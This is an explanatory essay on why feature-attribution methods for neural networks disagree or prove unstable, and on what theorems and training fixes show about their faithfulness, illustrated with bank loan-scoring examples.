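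On tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad but disagreed with gradient times input and integrated gradients, which agreed with each other. This would be expected if the gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity and the other two measure contribution. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models may also be harder to approximate, and that each method may go wrong in its own way. In their tests, disagreement for neural networks was similar to that for logistic regression or stronger, which fits their suggestion. But methods can disagree even about a linear model that all of them describe exactly, so disagreement alone isn't evidence that any of them is wrong.

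Practitioners rarely settled disagreements by considering what the explanation was for. In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. When they thought two explanations disagreed, they chose SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7.0%. Their main reasons were the method's theory or publication date (33%), a match with their intuition (32%), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Relying on intuition is risky when looking for faults in a model, because the explanation of a faulty model may well be surprising.

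Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of practitioners had no principled way to resolve disagreements between explanations, but this figure comes from only 14 people who had encountered such disagreements at work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and the other two proposed measuring faithfulness.

### Retraining the network

Suppose two entries on a loan form, missed payments last month (x₁) and missed payments the month before (x₂), are equal for almost every customer. A bank's neural network could then learn to score risk as 2x₁, 2x₂ or x₁ + x₂ and give almost all of them the same score. The explanations would attribute the risk entirely to last month, entirely to the month before, or equally to both. The data barely distinguish these formulas, so which one the network learns may depend on its random starting weights.

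This is called model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give contradictory accounts of a murder. It can affect decisions as well as explanations. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) shows that equally accurate classifiers can make conflicting predictions about the same people.

In *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, a Bank of England staff paper, Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023) looked for the effect in credit scoring. They used records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, about 22% of whom defaulted. They trained 144 small networks, with hidden layers of 4 to 20 units, by combining four random seeds with different training lengths, learning rates, layer sizes and optimisers. They explained each network with a version of SHAP built on DeepLIFT.

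For each pair of networks, they measured the average absolute difference D between the predictions, and did the same for the SHAP values. They then rescaled each set of differences:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times \frac{D_{\max} - D}{D_{\max} - D_{\min}}.$$

The most similar pair scores 100 and the least similar 0. The main figures, 73.9 for predictions and 52.8 for explanations, are regression intercepts, although the paper calls them averages. They estimate how similar two networks are when none of the listed settings differ. A different seed lowered the estimate by 8.3 points for predictions and 3.9 for explanations.

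Among networks with more than 78% accuracy, last month's repayment status was the most important feature in 34% of cases and the customer's sex in 9% (12% in a later passage). Some features raised the predicted risk in one network and lowered it in another. Logistic regression, by contrast, gave consistent coefficients regardless of the fitting algorithm. A second experiment, on stock returns, produced a similar gap between predictions (intercepts of 85 to 89) and explanations (52 to 60). Kumar and colleagues conclude that the networks make similar predictions for different reasons.

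The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears from the figures. About 77.9% of the customers did not default, so a model that always predicted no default would be about 77.9% accurate, and the networks were only about 78–80% accurate. If some of them learned almost nothing, their attributions would all be close to zero, and chance would determine which feature ranked as most important.

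Accuracy may understate what the networks learned, however, because a network can rank customers by risk without changing many yes-or-no predictions. The paper reports an average loss of 0.13. If that is the squared error on test data, it is about a quarter below the 0.17 that a constant forecast would get. Most of the networks may therefore have learned something useful, but some may not have. Networks trained with plain gradient descent at the lowest learning rate, 0.00001, may have stopped far short of a good fit.

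Last month's repayment status was the most important feature in 34% of the networks and the least important in another 34%. The paper doesn't explain this split, but it could arise if the ranking used signed averages, because a feature with a large negative average would then rank last.

The two similarity scores can't be compared directly either, because each depends on the pair of networks whose predictions differ most. Suppose the closest pair makes identical predictions and a typical pair differs by 0.02. If the most different pair differs by 0.04, the typical pair scores 50. If one badly trained network raises that maximum to 0.20, the typical pair scores 90, although its predictions haven't changed. The gap between 73.9 and 52.8 might therefore reflect a few networks with unusual predictions.

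The comparison with logistic regression changes both the model and the explanation method. Logistic regression's coefficients come straight from the model, while the networks' scores come from an approximate SHAP calculation. Logistic regression also normally has a single best fit for a given dataset, so different fitting algorithms should produce the same coefficients. A fairer test would apply SHAP to both kinds of model and retrain both on different samples of customers. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP's approximations may add noise, and that they tested only one credit dataset and one explanation method.

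### Separating noise from real differences

If someone retrains a network and explains it again, the new explanation can differ both because the network has changed and because the software has drawn new samples. For an estimated attribution φ̂ of a randomly trained network f, the total variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_f\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi \mid f)\big]}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_f\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi \mid f]\big)}_{\text{differences between networks}}.$$

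More samples reduce the sampling error but not the differences between networks. A bank can estimate the sampling error by explaining one fixed network several times.

Hwang and colleagues changed the training seed and the background sample separately to compare their effects. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on smaller datasets such as German Credit, while new background rows caused more on larger ones such as Give Me Some Credit. The Taiwanese dataset is closer in size to the larger ones, so researchers who retrain networks on it could mistake sampling noise for differences between networks if they draw new background rows each time.

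Changing the test data can exaggerate the differences too. *The Attribution Impossibility* compared feature rankings from 50 models with different seeds. When each seed also changed the split between training and test data, 37% of feature pairs had an unstable order. When every model used the same training and test data, the figure fell to 23%, so most of the instability remained when only the seed changed.

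*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) addresses several weaknesses in the Bank of England study. The researchers trained groups of 100 networks with identical settings, changing only the starting weights, the order of the training examples, or dropout (which randomly switches units off during training). They compared two networks only if both were close in accuracy to the best in the group, and only on inputs that both put in the same class. On one dataset the networks recognised 26 spoken letters with about 86% accuracy, so they had clearly learned a lot.

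On tabular data, explanations generally shared fewer top features when the starting weights changed than when the order of the training examples or the dropout changed. The pattern was similar for four explanation methods. One of them, the plain gradient, uses neither random samples nor a baseline, so sampling error and the choice of baseline cannot explain its results.

On images, the starting weights mattered less compared with the other two sources. The overlap in top pixels hardly changed when Apicella and colleagues narrowed the permitted gap in accuracy from 3 percentage points to 0.1, so differences in accuracy don't seem to be why the explanations differed. In some groups of networks trained on CIFAR-10, at least two networks also disagreed about the label of up to half the images.

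None of these datasets concerns credit, where the size of the effect may differ. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) tested credit card default models and found that the consistency of a variable's SHAP values across model runs depends on how important the variable is. A bank therefore can't assume that one stability figure applies to every reason it gives for a credit decision.

Whether differences between networks matter depends on what someone wants to learn. An applicant refused a loan wants to know why the bank's network refused her, and her explanation isn't wrong just because another network would have used other features. An economist studying why people default can't rely on one network, since an equally accurate one might suggest a different cause. The differences also matter to the applicant if the bank retrains its network before she applies again. She could submit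 the same form and be refused again for a different reason, with both explanations accurate for the network in use at the time.

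## What a stable explanation can and cannot tell about the model

Stability alone doesn't show that an explanation reflects the model. If a bank's explanation method gave an applicant the same reasons after a trivial edit to her form, a new random sample or a retraining of the network, she might reasonably trust them more. But a procedure that returns the same bright disc for every image is just as stable, and the disc has nothing to do with any network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some popular methods come surprisingly close to this.

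### Saliency maps of a randomised network

In their main test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers. The resulting network can't classify anything, so a saliency map that reflects what the original network learned should look very different afterwards. They randomised the output layer first and then worked down towards the input, comparing each new map with the original. In another version, they randomised a single layer and left the others alone. They tested Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomised in 17 steps, and small networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing.

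The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps hardly changed however much of the network was random. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back through the network, which makes the maps look cleaner. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed.

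Integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and their ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when the signs of the scores were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a white digit on black, the background pixels are zero, so gradient times input is zero there for every network. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers, the image's structure still dominated the result.

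Saliency maps of untrained convolutional networks can also show outlines. If a network slides one 3-by-3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. In a uniform area the pattern is the same everywhere, so every pixel has the same gradient, but at an edge the pattern changes. Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no network. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in a saliency map could easily take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird.

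Another version of the test randomises the data. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them, though the networks could only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit's strokes. If an explanation of CT scans stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

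### Criticism of the test

Later work disputes how much a pass or a fail means. In *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly replied to an early version of the finding. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites their reply as showing that integrated gradients passes if one keeps the signs of the attributions.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of images. A digit is the only object in its picture, so a correct map for a trained network highlights it, and a correct map for a random network may well highlight it too. They designed tasks in which the two correct maps would differ. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes an added shape. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape, and both reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation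 highlighted the right object for each, and these maps clearly differed from the ones it produced for a random network. It did equally well on pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation therefore responds to training, at least on some tasks.

Binder and colleagues show that a method can also pass for the wrong reason. One common measure of similarity between two maps A and B, called SSIM, contains the factor

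$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, their covariance is about zero and so is the factor. Noise therefore gets an almost perfect score for sensitivity to the network. The plain gradient may owe some of its good result to this, since gradients in deep networks can themselves resemble noise.

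They also point out that randomising the top layers leaves much of a network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the patch still can't affect the output, and a faithful map should still leave it blank. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential. If one of two equally large groups of units is at least ten times as active as the other, Binder and colleagues' formula gives the less active group at most about a 3% chance, under random weights, of outweighing a positive contribution from the more active one. In networks with skip connections, randomising one layer can leave the class scores highly correlated with the originals.

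This helps to explain why a map might survive partial randomisation, but it doesn't fully explain why guided backpropagation's maps barely changed even when every layer was random. Yet when Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 photographs, guided backpropagation was much better than the gradient or integrated gradients at finding patches the network relied on. A map that mostly traces the main object could do well on such photographs whether or not it reflects what the network learned. Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether the weights have any effect on a map, not to rank the methods that pass.

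Sometimes stability and faithfulness are incompatible. The two networks described earlier score risk almost identically, but one uses last month's missed payments and the other uses those from the month before. A faithful ranking of features puts last month first for one network and second for the other, while a stable ranking has to be the same for both. *The Attribution Impossibility* gives a four-line, computer-checked proof that no ranking can be both faithful and stable if it must order every pair of features. One solution is to leave the pair unranked.

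### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Passing the randomisation test shows only that an explanation depends on the network in some way. An applicant needs to know something more specific, such as whether a higher income would raise her score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods, the attribution she receives may not help her answer that question at all.

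Their theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and the baseline score. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

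Suppose a bank scores applicants on income alone, and the baseline is an income of zero, which scores 0. Model A adds 2 points for every $10,000 of income. Model B adds 4 points for every $10,000 up to $20,000, then subtracts 2 points for every $10,000 above that. An applicant who earns $30,000 scores 6 under both models, so every complete method gives her income an attribution of 6. But earning more would raise her score under model A and lower it under model B.

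Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any attribution and any two kinds of local behaviour. Suppose a reader uses one feature's attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls with that feature. Let the specificity be her lowest probability of being right over all models in which it rises, and the sensitivity her lowest probability over all models in which it falls. Then, however she interprets the attribution,

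$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Flipping a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1.

The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the applicant's value and that the baseline puts some weight outside the range she is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes every function that behaves as required within that range and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models don't. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions can fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

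The plain gradient, which isn't complete, separates the two income models, with values of 2 and −2. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes to a feature, the gradient always detects whether a score is sensitive to that feature, while methods that are both complete and linear can still do no better than chance. For larger changes, the gradient can fail too.

A worst-case theorem does not show how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for one simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn from a bell curve, the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time under certain conditions. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to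 guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

Part of that result probably comes from interpreting a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature raises the score. That interpretation fails even for the linear loan model, where a below-average income gets a SHAP value of −2 although more income would help. If the features are symmetrical around their averages, this interpretation would be right about half the time for any linear model. A reader who knew the model was linear could divide −2 by the applicant's income minus the average, −1, and recover the correct weight of 2. The same problem would also explain why integrated gradients did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline, since no value is below the minimum. The theorem doesn't depend on this interpretation,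 and Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that uses attributions in much the same way.

### Which models an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues ask a broader question: does an explanation give its reader any information about the model beyond the prediction? They start from what she already knows, which they represent as a class 𝓕 of possible models. The bank might have told her, for instance, that it uses a decision tree. When she learns her score, she can rule out every model that would have given her a different one. When she also receives an explanation 𝓔, she can rule out every model that would have produced a different explanation. If x₀ is her form and f the bank's model, what remains at each stage is

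$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal F : g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}, \qquad \mathcal F_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal F_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}.$$

An explanation that rules out only a few models may not be very useful. For example, the gradient of a decision tree is zero almost everywhere, because a tree's score changes in steps. A gradient of zero rules out only trees with a step exactly at x₀, and moving that step slightly gives a tree that makes the same predictions for everyone else in a sample.

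The definition of an informative explanation therefore looks at predictions for other people. Draw a random sample S of n applicants and list every combination of scores that the models in 𝓕_predict could give them. The explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a sample for which no model in 𝓕_explain can produce one of those combinations:

$$\Pr_S\big(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0.$$

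The bright disc fails this test because every model produces it. An explanation that only repeats the score also fails, even though it is perfectly faithful. An explanation can fail because of what the reader already knows, too. If she knows that every possible model is linear with the same weights, the gradient gives her no new information.

### A linear model with wiggles

The linear loan model was s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, with income x₁ and debts x₂ in tens of thousands of dollars. An applicant who knows that the model is linear can recover the whole formula from her score and the gradient (2, −3). She could then calculate any other applicant's score from their income and debts, so the gradient is as informative as possible.

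Now add a tiny ripple:

$$\tilde s = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1 + 0.01\sin(1000\,x_1).$$

No applicant's score changes by more than 0.01. But the gradient for income is now 2 + 10cos(1000x₁), which swings between −8 and 12 and repeats about every $63 of income. Another $1,000 would still raise the score of the applicant who earns $30,000 by about 0.2, yet the gradient at her income is about −7.8, which wrongly suggests that more income would lower her score.

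Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for linear functions but completely uninformative for functions that are only close to linear. Their proof takes any model that fits the applicant's score and changes it only in a region around her small enough to contain nobody else in the sample. The model can have any gradient inside that region, while everyone else's score stays the same. The gradient at one point therefore places no limit on the model's other predictions, however smooth the model looks at a larger scale.

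The same argument works for all differentiable functions and all polynomials. It even works if the slope can never exceed some known limit, because the slope could still change arbitrarily fast. What makes gradients informative is a limit on curvature as well. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most β, then

$$\big|f(x_0+\delta) - f(x_0) - \nabla f(x_0)^\top \delta\big| \le \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\delta\|^2.$$

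Suppose the refused applicant with a score of −2 receives the gradient (2, −3) and knows that β is 1. If her score changed in a straight line, cutting her debts by about $6,700 would get her the loan. The inequality guarantees that cutting them by $7,700 is enough, whatever the rest of the model looks like. If she knew only that β is at most 10,000, as in the rippled model, the most she could be sure of gaining by cutting her debts would be 0.00045 points. The definition counts the gradient as informative in both cases, so it is a very weak requirement.

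### SHAP, rules and counterfactuals

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are completely uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though these values depend on the model's behaviour far from the applicant. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and on its scores for inputs that share at least one exact value with hers. With continuous features, a random sample almost surely contains no such inputs. A deep enough tree can therefore give each person in the sample any score without changing the applicant's SHAP values, by putting a tiny box around each person and adjusting scores elsewhere to restore the average.

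The result holds even for a sum of single-feature trees, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. The applicant learns what her income contributed, but an income $1 higher could have a completely different effect.

SHAP becomes informative if the tree's depth has a known limit K. Such a tree has at most 2ᴷ leaves, and all inputs in a leaf get the same score. Once the inputs in a sample occupy all the leaves, there is no other leaf whose score could be changed to adjust the tree's average, so the SHAP values rule out some combinations of scores.

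Correlated features can make SHAP uninformative even for simple models. Günther and colleagues consider functions that are constant on each cell of a grid, with two features that are always equal. Missed payments in two successive months are nearly such a pair. If they were always equal, no customer would have missed a payment in only one of the two months, but SHAP would still test the model on that combination. The model could give any output there without changing a real customer's score.

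Anchors are explanations in the form of a rule, such as "applicants with debts above $25,000 get the same decision in 95% of cases". Such a rule is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, because any particular applicant in a sample could be among the 5%. A rule is informative for every tree only if it has no exceptions.

Counterfactuals differ in the same way. An ordinary search might find that an applicant with $60,000 in income and $10,000 in debts would get the loan. We then know the decision for that one application, but the model could still refuse someone who earns $60,001 and has the same debts. Günther and colleagues prove that such a counterfactual is uninformative if there is no limit on the model's complexity.

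A counterfactual guaranteed to be the closest is informative even for arbitrarily complex models, because every form closer to the applicant's must get the same decision as hers. In the linear loan model, the nearest approval is about $5,500 away in a straight line across income and debts, so every applicant closer than that is also refused. Heuristic searches don't guarantee this. Neither does a search that changes one feature at a time, even if it finds the smallest single-feature change, because it ignores changes to several features at once.

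Even a guaranteed closest counterfactual may not be what an applicant needs. It guarantees that any form closer to hers would be refused, but not that forms slightly beyond the approved one would also be approved. That second guarantee requires a limit on how fast the score can change. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance and the counterfactual scores f(x_C), every form within |f(x_C)|/L of the counterfactual gets the same decision. In the linear loan model, L is about 3.6, so the approval with a score of 10 would hold for every form within roughly $27,700 of the approved one.

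### Why more explanations don't help

Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of gradients, SHAP values or ordinary counterfactuals is still uninformative for the same unrestricted classes. A bank whose model comes from such a class therefore can't reveal it by publishing thousands of explanations or averaging SHAP values over all its customers. Changing a function on a tiny part of the input space is enough to match each explanation, and finitely many such changes leave it free almost everywhere else. Anchors are a partial exception, because two overlapping rules with exceptions can together imply a rule with no exceptions.

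This result depends on requiring certainty. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen applicants all receive the gradient (2, −3). If fewer than 99% of all applicants had that gradient, this would happen with a probability of less than 1 in 20,000, so a statistician would confidently expect the next applicant to have it too. Under Günther and colleagues' definition, these gradients don't rule out any predictions, because some strange model could have produced them by coincidence. Even the statistician couldn't be sure of the scores, which might jump sharply among the remaining 1%. But people rely on such probable inferences all the time, and Günther and colleagues leave them to future research.

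### How far the theorems reach

All these theorems concern tabular data, and most of them assume continuous features. On a real loan form, many applicants have exactly the same entry, such as "no missed payments", so the proof about SHAP doesn't apply directly. That proof is also about trees rather than neural networks, although Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers SHAP on ReLU networks.

The negative theorems apply to model classes with no limit on complexity, whereas a bank's network has a fixed number of parameters. If the network is smooth and its weights have known bounds, its curvature is also bounded, so the theorem on gradients doesn't rule out informative explanations. This may help very little, because the curvature bound for even a six-layer network can be hundreds of billions.

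The positive theorems can be just as hard to apply in practice. For a tree of depth 20, the proof that SHAP is informative needs a sample large enough to use all 2²⁰ leaves, or more than a million applicants. The Taiwanese credit card data cover only 30,000 customers. A smaller sample might be enough, but the proof doesn't establish that. The definition also covers only whether an explanation contains any information, not how much.

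It also matters who is asking. The theorems describe someone who sees a prediction and an explanation but can't run the model. A developer at the bank can simply change the income on a form and look at the new score. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse this approach for detecting whether a score responds to a feature at all. If the score changes by at most L per unit, n random tries within a range δ will find a response of at least ε with probability

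$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n.$$

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a response of 0.01, five tries give a 92% chance of success. For ten features at once, the number of tries needed rises to roughly 20,000. Even the developer needs a limit on how fast the score can change, because any number of tries could miss a narrow enough spike.

Under Günther and colleagues' definition, an explanation adds no information for someone who already knows the whole function. It can still save a developer time by helping them choose which of a network's thousands of inputs to test first, and if the choice is wrong, they only have to run a few more queries. Günther and colleagues say that explanations are useful for exploring data and debugging code, but they are concerned about high-stakes decisions, where people draw conclusions they cannot check.

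For those cases, they propose attaching information about how simple the model is. Von Luxburg, a co-author of the paper, also suggests adding "concrete, valid interpretations" to explanations in the abstract of a talk scheduled for December at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026). The added information could be a guarantee about the whole model, such as a maximum depth for a tree, or only about the area around one applicant. In the second case, the bank would report the gradient with a radius r and a rate δ, and certify that within that radius the gradient changes no faster than δ. Günther and colleagues prove that this certificate makes the gradient informative for any continuously differentiable model whose slope has a known limit.

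The refused applicant could then rely on her $7,700 figure if the bank certified a rate of 1 within $10,000 of her form. To certify that, the bank would need a proof that covers all the nearby inputs, because noise tests and searches try only some of them.

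## Methods that make explanations more stable, and what they cost

A bank can certify that its network's gradient changes slowly near an applicant only if this is true, and most networks would need a fix first. Some fixes smooth the explanation and leave the network unchanged. Others change how the network is trained, or replace it with a model that people can read. The choice matters to the applicant because smoothing only the explanation can give her a stable account of a network that still behaves erratically.

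### Smoothing the explanation

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved a photograph such a short distance that the first and last versions looked identical, and plotted the gradient at one pixel along the way. It fluctuated sharply. They reasoned that a local average would be more meaningful than the value at any one point, and proposed averaging the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

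$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla S(x+\epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

In "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise", noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, and averaging over more than 50 noisy copies of the image made little visible difference. The maps were judged by eye, since nobody knows what the correct map looks like. The paper also acknowledges that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient map may accurately show how the network decides.

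Dombrowski and colleagues smooth the network instead of the input. They copy the network, keep its weights, and replace every ReLU in the copy with softplus, which bends more gently when its parameter β is smaller. They then explain the copy but still use the original network for predictions.

The two methods are closely related. The slope of a ReLU is 1 if its input is positive and 0 otherwise, so its average over noisy copies is the probability that the noisy input is positive. That probability rises smoothly from 0 to 1, as the slope of softplus does. For a single unit ReLU(w · x), Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

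$$\mathbb E_\epsilon\big[\nabla\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot(x-\epsilon))\big] = \nabla\,\mathrm{softplus}_{\beta/\|w\|}(w\cdot x)$$

if the noise along w follows a particular bell curve, close to a normal distribution, whose width is proportional to 1/β. They have no such proof for deeper networks, but the two methods' maps look alike. Softplus needs one forward and one backward pass, and SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

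Both methods remove the jump in the gradient of the bank's score, max(x₁, x₂). With β = 10, the gradient is about (0.525, 0.475) at (1.00, 0.99) and about (0.475, 0.525) at (0.99, 1.00). SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives almost the same gradient at the first point, (0.528, 0.472), if it averages over enough noisy copies of the input. Each copy contributes either (1, 0) or (0, 1), so with 50 copies each component is typically off by about 0.07, and two runs could rank the applicant's risks differently.

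However, these are gradients of a different function from the one the bank uses. The softplus copy gives the applicant at (1.00, 0.99) a score of about 1.064 instead of 1.00. It gives an applicant with two risks of 0.75 a score of 0.819, which is above the bank's threshold of 0.8, so the copy would refuse someone the bank lends to. SmoothGrad has the same problem, because an average of gradients is the gradient of an average score, which the bank doesn't use to make decisions.

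The smoothed gradient can still be more useful. The applicant at (1.00, 0.99) has to reduce both risks to 0.80, and the smoothed gradient, (0.525, 0.475), at least points to both. Someone planning a large change cares more about the average slope over a neighbourhood than about the slope at one point. The bank would have to tell the applicant whether it is giving her the smoothed gradient or the gradient at her exact point.

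Smoothing also gives some protection against tampering. Dombrowski and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog almost invisibly so that its saliency map matched that of a cat photograph, while the network's outputs hardly changed. Lowering β restored the original map. The maps were much harder to manipulate even when the attack targeted the smoothed method directly, although the network itself remained as irregular as before.

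A softplus copy can behave very differently from the original network. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a trained ResNet50 that sorted pictures into ten classes, its explanations were almost perfectly stable, but its accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, no better than guessing. SmoothGrad has a smaller defect. *AdaptGrad* (2024) notes that the noise SmoothGrad adds pushes some pixels outside the valid range, making them darker than black, for instance, and estimates that these samples add as much as 12.62% noise to nearly every map. This is consistent with Kiourti and colleagues' tests, in which SmoothGrad was stable but predicted the effect of removing features poorly.

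Ideally, a fix would remove only the instability that comes from the explanation method. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* splits the change in an attribution into two parts: the network's response to the perturbation, which a faithful method should reflect, and a shift in how the method divides that response among the features. An adjustable setting controls the second part. Nobody can calculate the best setting in advance for ordinary networks. The calculation would be possible for networks whose score can never change faster than the input, but the paper leaves those networks to future work.

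### Changing the training

Suppose the bank had trained its network with softplus units from the start and arrived at the same smooth function. Then 1.064 would be the applicant's actual score, and the gradient (0.525, 0.475) would describe the network that refused her. The bank would also refuse the person with two risks of 0.75, unless it moved its threshold. Smoothing would then make both the explanations and the decisions more regular.

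Dombrowski and colleagues took this route in their second paper. They combined softplus units with weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, and a penalty on curvature:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_0 + \zeta\sum_x \|H(x)\|_F^2, \qquad \|H\|_F^2 = \mathbb E_v\,\|Hv\|^2.$$

Here 𝓛₀ is the ordinary training error, ζ sets the strength of the penalty and v is a random vector. The second equation makes the penalty practical to compute, because estimating Hv takes two backward passes, while computing the whole Hessian for one small colour image from CIFAR-10 would take 3,072, one per input value.

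After noise of 2.5% of the pixel range was added to the CIFAR-10 test images, the correlation between the original and new gradient maps was 0.32 for an ordinary network and 0.73 for one with all three measures. For integrated gradients, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.82. Moderate weight decay improved accuracy, and β values of 5 or 10 left it about the same, but strong settings of any of the three measures lowered it.

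Adversarial training makes predictions robust by training on the worst nearby version of each example:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big].$$

Several groups noticed that adversarially trained networks have gradients that line up better with what people see in a picture. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) tested whether training a network to have such gradients also makes it more robust. They trained networks to reproduce the gradient maps of an adversarially trained network. The new networks' predictions became more robust too, so the change in the maps was more than cosmetic.

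Adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy, though. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared it with ordinary training on three image datasets. Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 89.9% to 79.9% on pictures of clothing, from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on Imagenette. It also made the saliency maps concentrate on fewer pixels and change less when the images were noisy.

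Adversarial training made the maps less stable on all three datasets by another measure, relative output stability, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the network's output. This may be partly because training also makes the output change less. If a map changes by 10% while the score moves by 0.5, the ratio is 0.2. If training reduces these changes to 8% and 0.2, the ratio doubles to 0.4, although the map has become steadier. But there is also a real problem, because the gradient can change a lot even when the score barely moves.

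Bhusal and colleagues reduced the problem by blurring the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training. This recovered some or most of the lost output stability but lowered accuracy on Imagenette by another four points. In a study, 65 participants rated the resulting maps as more sufficient and trustworthy. Their ratings are weak evidence of faithfulness, because people can't see what the network computes.

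#### Larger training steps

Mehrpanah and colleagues found that training with a higher learning rate also reduces curvature, and takes less computation. Training moves the parameters downhill on the error in many short steps, and the learning rate η sets their length. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ is more than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the parameters leave the valley. A higher learning rate therefore prevents training from settling in the sharpest valleys.

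That limits curvature with respect to the parameters, whereas stable explanations need low curvature with respect to the input. The two are linked because a small change δ to the input has the same effect on the first layer as a small change to its weights:

$$W(x+\delta) = \Big(W + \frac{W\delta x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\Big)x.$$

Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that, on average, a higher learning rate gives lower input curvature. The proof assumes that training has nearly converged, that the error function is smooth, and that a ratio linking the two kinds of curvature doesn't fall as the learning rate rises.

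They tested the idea on Imagenette. The table shows accuracy and how much the gradient's direction changed under attack on average, from 0 (no change) to 2 (complete reversal).

| Training | ResNet50: accuracy | ResNet50: change | ViT-B/16: accuracy | ViT-B/16: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
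| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Smoother activation, before training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smoother activation, after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

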